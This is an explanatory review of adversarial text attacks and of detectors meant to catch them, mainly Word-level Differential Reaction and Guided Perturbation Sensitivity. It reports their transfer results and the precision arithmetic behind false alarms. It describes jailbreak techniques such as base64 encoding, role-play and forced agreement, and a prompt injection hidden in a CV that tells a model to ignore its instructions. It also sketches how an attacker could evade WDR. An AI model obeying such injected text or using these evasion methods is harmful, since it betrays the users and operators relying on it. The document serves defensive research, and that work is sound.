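# Can One Detector Catch Every Adversarial Text Attack?

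## What a universal detector would have to do

Adversarial text attacks are inputs that someone has altered or composed to make a language model misclassify a text, disobey its instructions or produce harmful output. For example, a classifier that sorts film reviews by sentiment gives a negative label to the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". It gives a positive label to "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality", although only three words have changed and the meaning is the same. Detectors are programs that try to flag adversarial inputs. Researchers have built many detectors, usually for one kind of attack, and disagree on whether a single detector could catch every kind.

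### Kinds of attack

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, produced the altered sentence with TextFooler, a program that needs only to query the classifier and read its confidence scores. TextFooler ranks the words by influence, deleting each in turn and measuring how the scores change. Starting with the most influential word, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms of the same part of speech, discarding any that change the sentence's meaning too much according to an automatic measure. If a substitute flips the label, the program stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on. Against BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, the attack cut accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six.

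This word-level attack replaces words with similar ones until a classifier's output changes. Given a classifier F and an original text X, Jin and colleagues aim to produce an altered text X′ such that F(X′) differs from F(X) and the similarity of X and X′ is at least a fixed minimum.

A character-level attack changes letters within words, and the results usually look like typos. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a review that praises a film as "relentless and beautiful". Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" switches the classifier's label from positive to negative. The attack changes only the inner letters of a word, because people can still read a jumbled word if its first and last letters stay in place. One well-chosen edit per sentence cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%.

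Jailbreaks and prompt injections came later, with models that write text and follow instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a language model give output that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection places instructions in a model's input, often in a document it reads, to override what its user or operator asked for. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates the two partly by who the attacker is. The system's own user writes a jailbreak, while an indirect prompt injection comes from a third party and often harms the user. David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

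Neither of these attacks needs a clean original text. An attacker can write a jailbreak from scratch, and the hidden line in the CV is a new line, not an altered version of an existing one. The model's output is also free text, so there is no label to flip, and whether the attack has succeeded depends on what the developer meant to forbid or the operator meant to ask.

To build a dataset of word-level attacks, a researcher can take a thousand reviews, attack each one, and get matched pairs that differ only in the altered words. For jailbreaks, the harmless prompts usually have to come from a separate source, so they may differ from the jailbreaks in topic, length or style as well as in intent. A detector can then score well by learning the other differences rather than intent, without learning anything about jailbreaks.

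Researchers also disagree, usually without saying so, about whether a failed attempt counts as an attack. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, keep only altered texts that fooled the classifier. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, count an injection as an attack whether or not any model would have obeyed it. A detector that looks for a model's unusual reaction should do well on test sets like GPS's but may fail on ones like PIDS-Bench, where some attacks provoke no reaction.

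### What can change between the laboratory and use

The model under attack is called the victim model. A detector is any procedure that labels an input to the victim model as an attack or as benign; it does not have to correct the victim model's answer. The spelling corrector that Pruthi and colleagues place in front of a classifier is therefore a defence but not a detector, because it repairs the text without labelling it. Some detectors use only the text, while others query the victim model repeatedly or use its internal activations.

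Attack shift means testing a detector on an attack its makers didn't use to build it. Tuck and Verma, for instance, train on texts from TextFooler and test on texts from DeepWordBug, a character-level attack. Dataset shift changes the source of the texts. Tuck and Verma train on customer reviews from Yelp and test on film reviews from IMDB. Model shift changes the victim model, which they switch from RoBERTa to DeBERTa, two successors of BERT with different internal designs.

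Dataset shift can make a detector miss attacks or flag harmless text. When Shire and Kim moved detectors to new subject areas, one missed more than half of the injections in text about code. Another caught as many attacks as before but flagged a quarter of harmless legal text.

Model shift includes changes in size as well as architecture. A detector that uses only text can be used unchanged on a larger victim model, though it may work less well. This is often impossible for a detector that uses activations, because a larger model in the same family usually has longer internal vectors, which a classifier fitted to shorter ones cannot accept as input.

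A new victim also changes which texts are attacks. Jin and colleagues altered IMDB reviews until they fooled an LSTM, an older type of neural network, then gave the same reviews to BERT, which labelled 87.9% of them correctly. A fair test of model shift therefore needs new attacks made against the new victim. These may differ from the old ones, so the test may also involve some attack shift.

### Three meanings of "universal"

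People who call a detector universal, or general, or agnostic, may be making any of three claims.

The strongest claim is that one trained detector works everywhere without changes. To test it, a researcher freezes the whole detector, including the score threshold for flagging an input, and runs it on attacks, datasets and victim models that weren't used to build it. One bad failure is enough to refute the claim. Passing every test still wouldn't fully establish it, because people keep inventing attacks, and an adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector, can design inputs to evade it.

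A more modest claim is that one method works everywhere once somebody refits it. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) calls its detector "model-agnostic" because the method assumes nothing about the victim model's architecture. That doesn't settle whether the trained detector works on a new victim model or needs new training examples from it. The paper claims that it works without retraining, which is a bolder claim and needs its own evidence. To test the modest claim, one would repeat the whole method in each setting, with the same design choices, and compare the result with the best specialised detector for that setting. If the method needs labelled examples of each attack, it offers no protection against an attack that nobody has seen, even if it passes this test. The test is also a low bar, because anyone can train an ordinary text classifier on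 labelled examples of any attack.

The remaining claim is that all attacks share one signal, whether or not anyone can use it to judge a single input. Testing this means measuring some quantity in many attacked and many benign texts for each attack, then checking whether the averages differ in the same direction every time.

A difference in averages can be real and still useless for detection. Suppose the quantity follows a bell curve of the same width for benign texts and attacks, but the average for attacks is a tenth of a standard deviation higher. With 10,000 texts of each kind, the gap is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet a randomly chosen attack has a higher value than a randomly chosen benign text only about 53 times in 100.

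A detector could work on every kind of attack without relying on a signal they all share. A large classifier trained on twenty kinds of attack might learn a separate cue for each and appear universal until it is tested on a twenty-first. Researchers can distinguish a shared signal from separate cues by leaving whole kinds of attack out of the training data and testing the detector on them. The strength of much of the evidence on universal detectors depends on how strictly they did this.

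### Whether attacks have anything in common

Adversarial text attacks may all share a detectable property, because an attack succeeds only if it makes the victim model do something it would not otherwise have done. Something in the input must therefore be pushing the model off its normal behaviour, and that push ought to be measurable whatever the attack looks like. *UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prompt injections, strings of odd symbols that derail a model, and backdoors (trigger words planted in a model during training) "share a common mechanism", a trigger somewhere in the prompt that steers the output. If so, hiding a few words at a time should reveal the trigger, because hiding part of it will change the output far more than hiding other words does.

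Lin and colleagues prove a version of this, but only if the model's loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the attacker's intended output, is more sensitive to hiding trigger words than to hiding other words. Much of the argument depends on that assumption. They acknowledge that a trigger with redundant parts may still work when one part is hidden, and that hiding an important word in a harmless prompt can also change the output.

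Tuck and Verma give a geometric version for classifiers. Earlier work, mostly on images, found that adversarial inputs lie near the boundary where a classifier changes its answer, so a small further change should affect the classifier's output more for them than for ordinary text. This fits attacks like TextFooler well, because TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, which tends to leave the text just past the boundary. It is less clear why this should hold for a long jailbreak written by a person, who has no reason to stop at the boundary.

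The opposing view is that attacks work by different means and leave different traces. Mosca and colleagues point out that spelling and grammar checks work against character-level attacks, such as misspellings, but do little against word-level ones, which leave the English correct. Jailbreaks also differ from one another. NIST describes some that put a request into a form that the model can interpret but its safety training did not cover, such as base64 (a way of encoding text as letters and digits) or a less common language. Others exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for example by giving it a role to play or telling it to begin its answer with an agreement. Still others come from an automatic search. A base64 string and a long role-play prompt have little in common as text, and it is an open question whether they have more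 in common inside the model.

Prompt injection is the hardest case for the shared-property view. A model that obeys the hidden line in the CV is following an instruction, as it normally does. David C argues that a language model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token (a small piece of text). On that account, the model may be working normally, and the problem is that the instruction came from the applicant instead of the recruiter. A defender of the shared property can answer that the hidden line still has an outsized effect on the output, which removing it would show, but removing the recruiter's own instruction would also have a large effect.

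So the dispute depends as much on harmless prompts as on attacks. A property that every attack shares does little to help a detector if many harmless prompts have it too. Some harmless prompts are strange, since people paste in code, quote attacks to discuss them, and ask models to play characters. One of Shire and Kim's detectors flagged 59% of harmless prompts on security-related topics that had wording such as a request to act as someone, compared with 25% of those without it.

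The two views can appear in the same paper. Tuck and Verma write that their measurements capture "universal adversarial signatures", but they also conclude that effective detection is "attack-type specific". Both claims could be true if the attacks they studied share a signal but the best way to find it differs from one attack to another. That would weaken the case for a single unchanged detector, though not for a shared signal.

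### Counting false alarms

Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, but when attacks are rare, a much larger share of the alarms that someone has to deal with are false.

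Suppose 100,000 prompts reach a chatbot, 100 of them are attacks, and the detector catches 90 of those attacks. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 benign prompts, so only about 1.8% of its alarms are real. At a rate of 1%, it raises 999 false alarms, and about 8.3% of its alarms are real. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, work through the same figures at 1% for warnings about faked callers, and add that the tolerable rate depends on how much trouble an alarm causes. Many false alarms may be acceptable if each one prompts a telephone check before a large bank transfer, but not if each one blocks a routine call.

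The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. If π is the proportion of inputs that are attacks, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The F1 score combines precision and recall at one threshold as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Because it contains precision, it changes with the proportion of attacks in the test. Researchers often test on sets in which about half the inputs are attacks, and the same detector then looks very different:

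| False-positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 prompts | Alarms that are real | F1 in this traffic | F1 if half the inputs are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 47% | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The three settings score almost the same on the balanced test, although one produces fifty times as many false alarms as another. Shire and Kim calculated that a real prompt-injection detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on held-out data would have a precision of only 0.070 if there were 999 benign inputs for every attack.

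AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect; the barely separated bell curves described earlier have an AUROC of 0.53. AUROC is a fair measure of how well a detector ranks inputs, but it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody could use. If the two bell curves have equal width and are far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.95, the detector catches half of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 22% of them at a rate of 0.1%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised about twelve false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases.

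For this reason, several recent studies report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate: 1% in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), and as little as 0.1% in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). Even this measure can overstate a detector's performance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* sets the threshold on the same benign texts it uses for evaluation, and notes that anyone deploying the detector would have to choose the threshold in advance. When the dataset changes, a detector may still rank inputs well while all its scores rise, so that a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign inputs flags 10%. Its AUROC would stay the same, but the detector would have failed to work everywhere without adjustment. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) therefore treats the data used to set the threshold as part of the detector's security configuration, and calls for reporting the actual false-positive rate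 on realistic traffic.

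## Word-level Differential Reaction: trained on one attack, tested on others

In 2022 Mosca and colleagues trained a detector on one attack against one film-review classifier. Without retraining it, they tested it on other classifiers, texts and attacks, and concluded that it had "full transferability capabilities". This was an early version of the strongest of the three claims about universal detectors, and their tables are detailed enough to check it.

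### How the score works

The detector uses a score called Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR). A word-level attack changes as few words as possible, so the new label depends on those few words. Removing one of them should make the classifier return to its earlier label. The label of an ordinary text usually depends on many words, so removing one rarely changes it.

To compute the scores, the detector first runs the classifier on the whole text and records the predicted class. It then goes through the text one word at a time, replacing each with a placeholder that means "unknown word", and runs the classifier again. For every class the classifier produces a logit, a raw score that it later converts into a probability. A word's WDR is the logit of the originally predicted class minus the highest logit of any other class, with that word missing:

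WDR(xᵢ) = f(x without xᵢ) for class y* − the largest f(x without xᵢ) for any class other than y*

Here xᵢ is the word, f gives the logits and y* is the class the classifier predicted for the complete text. A positive score means that the prediction stays the same without the word, and a negative score means that it changes. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so a score of 3 means that the classifier still gives y* about 20 times the probability of the runner-up.

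Mosca and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who calls a film "absolutely the worst trash" and "a sick joke". The classifier correctly labels the review negative. An attack changes "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the label becomes positive.

| Word removed | Score in the original review | Word removed | Score in the attacked review |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.89 | none | 4.02 |
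| worst | 3.43 | tough | −3.64 |
| sick | 6.76 | silly | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 6.86 | absolutely | 0.79 |
| realized | 6.89 | realized | 2.43 |

Removing "worst", the most important word in the original review, leaves logits of 1.68 for negative and −1.75 for positive, so the score is +3.43 and the label stays the same. Removing "tough" from the attacked review leaves logits of 2.14 for negative and −1.50 for positive. The predicted class was positive, so the score is −1.50 − 2.14 = −3.64, and the classifier returns to the correct label. Even words the attack didn't change have become more important. Removing "absolutely" barely changes the original review's score but lowers the attacked review's from 4.02 to 0.79, close to the point where the label would change.

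The detector sorts a text's scores and adds zeros at the end so that all lists have the same length. Sorting removes any record of which word produced each score and where that word appeared. A second, much smaller classifier learns to tell the lists of attacked texts from those of original texts. Mosca and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier and got F1 scores between 90.4% and 92.4%, so the choice made little difference. They chose XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Theirs had 29 trees, each at most three questions deep.

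The method is model-agnostic because it needs only the logits, which any ordinary classifier produces. It works with any number of classes because the formula compares the predicted class with the highest-scoring other class. The detector can therefore accept scores from a new classifier without any change to its inputs, but the cut-offs it learned on the old classifier may not suit the new one, since some classifiers produce larger logits than others.

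### The attacks and the rival detector

Mosca and colleagues trained their main detector on 3,000 IMDb film reviews, half of them altered by the PWWS attack to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They trained a second detector, also using PWWS, on 2,400 items from AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. Almost every test set had 500 texts, half of them altered. They repeated the training on 30 splits of the data and averaged the results.

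*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the PWWS attack. For each word, PWWS picks the synonym from WordNet, a large lexical database of English, that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. To decide which words to replace first, it also measures how far that confidence falls when each word is replaced with an unknown token. It then replaces words in that order until the predicted label changes.

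Mosca and colleagues used three other attacks only for testing. One was TextFooler. Another, the improved genetic algorithm (IGA), alters many copies of a text and carries forward those that come closest to changing the output. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) explains that the earlier algorithm IGA is based on picks a word at random and swaps it. Mosca and colleagues ran all four attacks with the open-source library TextAttack, whose version of IGA chooses substitutes with similar embeddings, which are numerical representations of words.

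The last attack, *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), hides a word and uses BERT, a language model, to fill the gap. It then discards suggestions that are a different part of speech or move the sentence too far from its original meaning. The results tend to read more naturally than TextFooler's. TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". BAE can also insert words, but TextAttack's *Attack Recipes API* lists only the mode that replaces them.

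For comparison, Mosca and colleagues ran FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions), which they considered the best existing detector. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, who introduced FGWS in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), had noticed that attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones. On IMDb, the words that PWWS removed were typically about twelve times as common in the training data as the words it inserted.

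FGWS reverses the swap. For each word rarer than a set cut-off, it gathers words of similar meaning from WordNet and word embeddings and substitutes the most common one. If the classifier's confidence in its original answer then drops by more than a threshold, FGWS flags the text. In one of Mozes and colleagues' examples, PWWS had replaced "smart" and "sweet" with "impertinent" and "odoriferous" in a one-line review of a romantic comedy, which changed the classifier's label to negative. FGWS restored both words, and the classifier was again 99.9% confident that the review was positive.

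### Results away from home

The table shows results for the detector trained on PWWS attacks against DistilBERT, using IMDb reviews. All figures are percentages. RTMR is a set of short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and CNN is a convolutional neural network, an older design than BERT.

| Victim model | Texts | Attack | WDR: F1 | WDR: attacks caught | FGWS: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | IMDb | PWWS | 92.1 | 94.2 | 89.5 |
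| BERT | IMDb | PWWS | 92.4 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| LSTM | IMDb | PWWS | 84.1 | 86.8 | 80.0 |
| CNN | IMDb | PWWS | 84.3 | 90.0 | 86.3 |
| DistilBERT | AG News | PWWS | 93.1 | 96.1 | 89.5 |
| DistilBERT | RTMR | PWWS | 74.1 | 85.1 | 78.9 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | TextFooler | 94.2 | 97.3 | 86.0 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | IGA | 88.5 | 95.5 | 83.8 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | BAE | 88.0 | 96.3 | 65.6 |
| DistilBERT | RTMR | IGA | 70.4 | 90.2 | 68.1 |
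| DistilBERT | RTMR | BAE | 68.5 | 82.2 | 29.4 |
| DistilBERT | AG News | BAE | 81.0 | 95.4 | 55.8 |
| BERT | Yelp | PWWS | 89.4 | 85.3 | 91.2 |
| BERT | Yelp | TextFooler | 95.9 | 97.5 | 90.5 |

The most impressive result is the transfer from film reviews to news. The detector trained on IMDb reviews scored 93.1% on AG News, against 93.6% for the one trained on AG News, even though the subject matter differs and the classifier chooses between four topics instead of two sentiments. In the opposite direction, the AG News detector scored 91.4% on IMDb, against 92.1% for the one trained on IMDb. With the attack and victim model held fixed, changing the dataset lowered the score by less than a percentage point in both directions.

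Changing the victim model gave mixed results. Switching to BERT made no difference, as might be expected since DistilBERT is distilled from it, but the score fell to about 84% on the LSTM and the CNN. Differences in logit size may be responsible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, observe that these older models typically give the predicted label more moderate scores, so the cut-offs that suit DistilBERT may not suit them. But the AG News detector, also trained on DistilBERT, scored 94.0% on an LSTM and 91.1% on a CNN, so a detector can still score well on older architectures.

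TextFooler was easier to detect than the attack in the training data. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, found the same in their own tests of WDR. They suggest that TextFooler leaves its texts so close to the classifier's boundary that hiding a word easily undoes the attack.

On BAE, the detector's F1 score fell to 88.0%, entirely because it raised more false alarms. It caught 96.3% of the BAE attacks, compared with 94.2% of the PWWS attacks it had trained on. Mosca and colleagues do not list false-positive rates in their transfer tables, but on a balanced test set the rate can be calculated from the F1 score and the share of attacks caught. It was about 10% on PWWS and between 20% and 23% on BAE, depending on which of two common versions of F1 the tables use.

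This is odd, because the film reviews, the classifier and the detector were the same in both tests, and only the attacked half should have changed. It may have happened because each test set pairs successful attacks with their originals. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that BAE's replacement mode left a BERT classifier with 46% accuracy on IMDb, compared with 32% for TextFooler, so BAE fails more often. The reviews on which it succeeds may be those whose labels were already easy to change, and such originals would set off more false alarms. If so, the BAE result overstates how often the detector would flag ordinary reviews.

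### Short reviews

The detector did worst on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, with F1 scores of 74.1% against PWWS, 70.4% against IGA and 68.5% against BAE. Mosca and colleagues attribute this to the reviews' short length. A short text may contain only a few words that matter to the classifier, so an ordinary word can have as much influence as one planted by an attacker. For instance, if a one-line review praises a film with a single adjective, hiding that adjective can change the label even though nobody has tampered with the text.

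The pattern of errors fits the paper's explanation. The detector still caught 85.1% of the PWWS attacks, because hiding a word the attacker had substituted still restored the original label. But the scores imply a false-positive rate of 36% to 45% with PWWS and 44% to 58% with BAE. A detector that flags so many harmless reviews would be useless in most applications. Its performance also depended heavily on which texts it had trained on. Across the 30 training splits, the 95% confidence interval for the share of PWWS attacks caught was 8.6 points either side of the average, compared with 1.1 points in the original setting.

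A bad score in a new setting can mean that the detector transferred poorly or that the setting is hard for any detector of its type. To tell which, Mosca and colleagues would have needed a detector trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, but they did not report one. In tests published in 2023, Zhang and colleagues adjusted WDR to get its best results and tried it on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences averaging 20 words. The F1 scores ranged from 70% to 81%, compared with 81% to 97% on IMDb and AG News. The WDR score itself therefore seems less informative for short texts, and retraining the detector would probably not fix that.

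Padding may slightly worsen performance. Mosca and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a model's decision, and found that the first three scores in the sorted list had the most influence. Negative scores pointed towards an attack, as they had hoped. But the 109th, 164th and 247th positions were also among the most influential, and in a short review those positions contain only the added zeros. The detector trained on AG News, whose articles average 43 words, did slightly better on all three Rotten Tomatoes tests than the one trained on IMDb, whose reviews average 215, but the differences were small compared with the uncertainty.

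FGWS has trouble with short texts too. In Mozes and colleagues' own experiments against RoBERTa, its F1 scores were 82% to 91% on IMDb but 68% to 80% on SST-2. FGWS changes only rare words, and a short text may have very few of them.

### Where the frequency signal disappears

FGWS did much worse than WDR against BAE. Its score fell from 89.5% on PWWS to 65.6% on BAE for the same IMDb reviews, and to 29.4% on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, where it caught only 18.5% of the attacks.

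The likely cause is that BAE does not need rare words. A language model asked to fill a gap tends to suggest words that fit the context, which are often common ones, such as "movie" and "enough" in the altered sentence above. FGWS then finds nothing to replace. Mozes and colleagues had already written that it was an open question whether their method would work when the difference in frequency was less evident. When they forced the older attacks to use equally common substitutes, the attacks became much weaker because fewer candidates were left. BAE avoids this limitation by getting its candidates from a language model.

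FGWS beat WDR in five settings, all of which used PWWS: the CNN on IMDb, and the Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews with both trained versions of WDR. According to Zhang and colleagues (2023), one reason FGWS does well on PWWS is that the attack takes synonyms from WordNet and FGWS looks for replacements there too. The original word is therefore often among FGWS's candidates, so FGWS is partly a detector of attacks that use WordNet.

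Mosca and colleagues report that WDR scored higher than FGWS in 22 of 28 settings and led by 8.96 points on average across all of them. That average depends greatly on the mix of attacks. WDR led by about 30 points in the six settings with BAE, but by only about 3 in the 22 settings with other attacks, and by less than one point on PWWS alone. If they had tested only PWWS, the two detectors would have looked almost equally good, and the experiment would not have shown that FGWS depended on a pattern in the older attacks.

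### How far the claim reaches

Mosca and colleagues kept the detector the same and changed the victim model, dataset and attack, first separately and then together. This is the right kind of test for the claim that one detector can catch every attack, but the results support only the narrower claim that a detector trained on one word-substitution attack catches others in texts of at least moderate length. The results on short reviews rule out the broader claim.

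The four attacks are also similar in that they all try to change a text's correct label by replacing only a few words. PWWS, TextFooler and BAE each find the influential words by deleting or hiding them and measuring the change in the classifier's confidence, which is nearly the same measurement as WDR. All three stop as soon as the label changes. IGA searches differently, and the detector still caught 95.5% of its attacks on IMDb, which suggests that the attack and the detector don't need to use similar measurements. The small number of replacements probably matters more.

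WDR's results on TextFooler, IGA and BAE show little sign that it overfits to particular word-substitution attacks, although Tuck and Verma later claimed that detectors based on a classifier's outputs often overfit to particular attacks, citing WDR.

Mosca and colleagues designed WDR for word-level attacks and did not test it on character-level attacks, which would have been harder. They thought the same reasoning might apply to misspellings, since a misspelled word must also have a large effect to change the label. The 2023 tests support this. Against TextBugger and DeepWordBug, two attacks that work mainly by misspelling, WDR had F1 scores between 81% and 95% on IMDb and AG News. FGWS was left out because it could not find synonyms for some of the misspelled words. Zhang and colleagues tuned WDR for these comparisons, so their results show that the method can work on misspellings, but not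 that a detector trained only on word substitutions would recognise them.

The method is even harder to apply to jailbreaks and prompt injections, because its formula compares classes and a model that writes free text has none. The model's developers would first have to choose two outcomes to compare, such as refusing and complying.

### Thresholds, cost and attackers who adapt

By default, the detector flags a text when its estimated probability of an attack is above 0.5. Mosca and colleagues tried lower thresholds in the original setting, for users who would rather accept false alarms than miss an attack.

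| Threshold | Attacks caught | Originals wrongly flagged | Precision on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.2% | 10.5% | 92.5% |
| 0.4 | 96.4% | 12.5% | 92.3% |
| 0.3 | 97.6% | 14.1% | 92.4% |
| 0.15 | 98.4% | 17.7% | 91.5% |

They describe the loss of precision as small and recommend considering a lower threshold, particularly when attacks are rare and extra false alarms do little harm. At the earlier chatbot's rate of 100 attacks in 100,000 texts, the default threshold would catch about 95 attacks and raise about 10,500 false alarms. Lowering it to 0.15 would catch three more attacks and add about 7,200 false alarms, so the advice is sound only if a false alarm does almost no harm. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the published table does not go above 0.5.

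WDR also takes a lot of computation because it runs the classifier once for every word. An average IMDb review takes more than 200 runs, compared with one for classification alone. Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that copies of the classifier can share the work, which reduces the delay but not the amount of computation. Their own detector hides each word in turn, has a separate language model fill the gap, and checks whether the label changes. It beat WDR in most settings, with a similar order of computation.

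None of the attacks in these experiments was designed to evade the detector. Mosca and colleagues made adaptive attacks a priority for future work and warned that defences like theirs could encourage attacks that do not depend on a few influential words. WDR removes one word at a time, so an attacker could keep replacing words after the label had changed, until no single removal would change it back. Every score would then be positive, as in an ordinary text. The extra replacements might make the text less natural or alter its meaning, and the experiments don't show how many an attacker would need.

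## Guided Perturbation Sensitivity: transfer across attacks, datasets and models

Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS) hides words one at a time, like Word-level Differential Reaction, but it measures the effect on the victim model's internal representation of the text instead of on its output. Tuck and Verma, who presented GPS at AAAI 2026, tested it on new attacks, new datasets and a new victim model. They concluded that it generalises without retraining, but also that effective detection is "attack-type specific", which seems to contradict the first conclusion.

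### From a text to a sequence of numbers

A model such as RoBERTa turns every token of a text T into a vector at each layer. GPS averages the final-layer vectors to get a single vector for the whole text, its sentence embedding e(T).

GPS then ranks the words by importance. It computes the victim model's loss for the label the model predicted, then measures how strongly a small change to each word's input vector would affect that loss. The size of this gradient is the word's importance score. If the model splits a word into several tokens, GPS adds up their scores. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, although Tuck and Verma suggest that a substitute model could supply the gradients instead.

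Next, GPS masks each of the 20 most important words in turn, leaving the other words in place, and computes the sentence embedding again. The sensitivity of word k is the cosine distance between the two embeddings:

sₖ = 1 − e(T) · e(T with k masked) / (‖e(T)‖ × ‖e(T with k masked)‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Tuck and Verma illustrate it with the sentence "The film was severely awful", in which an attack changes "awful" to "terrible". In the attacked sentence, masking "film" gives a sensitivity of 0.010, masking "severely" gives 0.012, and masking "terrible" gives 0.028, twice the 0.014 for "awful" in the original. The 0.028 and 0.014 match the averages over all the experiments, so the example may not be a real measurement.

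Each word gets two numbers, its importance and its sensitivity, and words outside the top 20 get zeros. A BiLSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence forwards and backwards, learns to tell the sequences of attacked texts from those of benign ones. GPS keeps its scores in the order of the words, while Word-level Differential Reaction sorts its scores. Because each masked word contributes a distance rather than a vector, the BiLSTM can accept input from a victim model with vectors of any length.

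GPS also takes less computation on long texts. It needs 20 masked copies of a film review, while Word-level Differential Reaction needs more than 200. Masking five words gave over 98% of the performance of masking 50.

### The attacks

Tuck and Verma used IMDb film reviews, Yelp customer reviews and AG News articles. Their victim models were RoBERTa (125 million parameters) and DeBERTa (184 million). The three datasets, two models and three attacks made 18 combinations, each with 5,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing. They kept only attacks that changed the victim model's label.

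One of the attacks was TextFooler, which swaps influential words for near-synonyms. Another was BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which masks each word to find the influential ones, then uses BERT to generate replacements that fit the context. For the second step, BERT receives the complete sentence with the original word still visible, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well suggest "dog". Both attacks stop once the classifier gives a wrong answer.

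BERT-Attack changes fewer words than TextFooler because its substitutes suit the context. On Yelp reviews, Li and colleagues cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words. TextFooler changed 12.8% of the words and left accuracy at 6.6%. Tuck and Verma ran a simplified version of BERT-Attack that swaps only whole words. The original considers up to 48 substitutes for each piece of a word, so a word in four pieces can have up to about 5.3 million combinations.

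The remaining attack, DeepWordBug, works on characters. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) rank tokens by their importance to the classifier's prediction, then make simple changes to the letters of the top ones. The attack reduced accuracy by 68% on average for a word-level LSTM and by 48% for a character-level convolutional network.

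### The rival detectors

Tuck and Verma compared GPS with two other detectors that need access to the victim model's gradients. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calculates each word's influence on the predicted label in four ways, all based on gradients. A separate LSTM processes each set of values, and a small network combines the four outputs. If TextShield flags a text, it replaces the most influential words with common synonyms and classifies the text again.

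Shen and colleagues tested their detector on attacks it had not trained on. For each of four word-level attacks, they trained it on the other three, and it reached F1 scores of 90% to 98% on the one left out. In a further experiment, it scored about 85% on an attack that changes characters and 77% to 81% on two attacks that alter whole sentences. They wrote that generality and performance appear to conflict, in that defences covering every level of attack do worse than specialised ones, and success on one level does not carry over to another.

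The other rival measures how fragile the classifier's answer is. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, start from a text's input vectors, x₀, and the label y\* that the classifier has predicted. They then search for the small change to the vectors that raises the loss ℓ most:

maximise ℓ(x, y\*) over all x within a distance ε of x₀

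If the loss rises steeply, the text lies in a sharp, narrow dip of the loss surface, and the detector flags it. Ordinary texts tend to lie in wider, flatter dips. The search takes several steps, and Zheng and colleagues adjust the step size so that the search gets equally close to the maximum loss for every text. Without this adjustment, accuracy on one set of short film reviews fell from 90.2% to 78.9%.

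The sharpness detector has no trained classifier, only a threshold and a few settings, which Zheng and colleagues chose using attacked validation texts. This strongly affects how the detector transfers.

### Twice as sensitive, whichever words are masked

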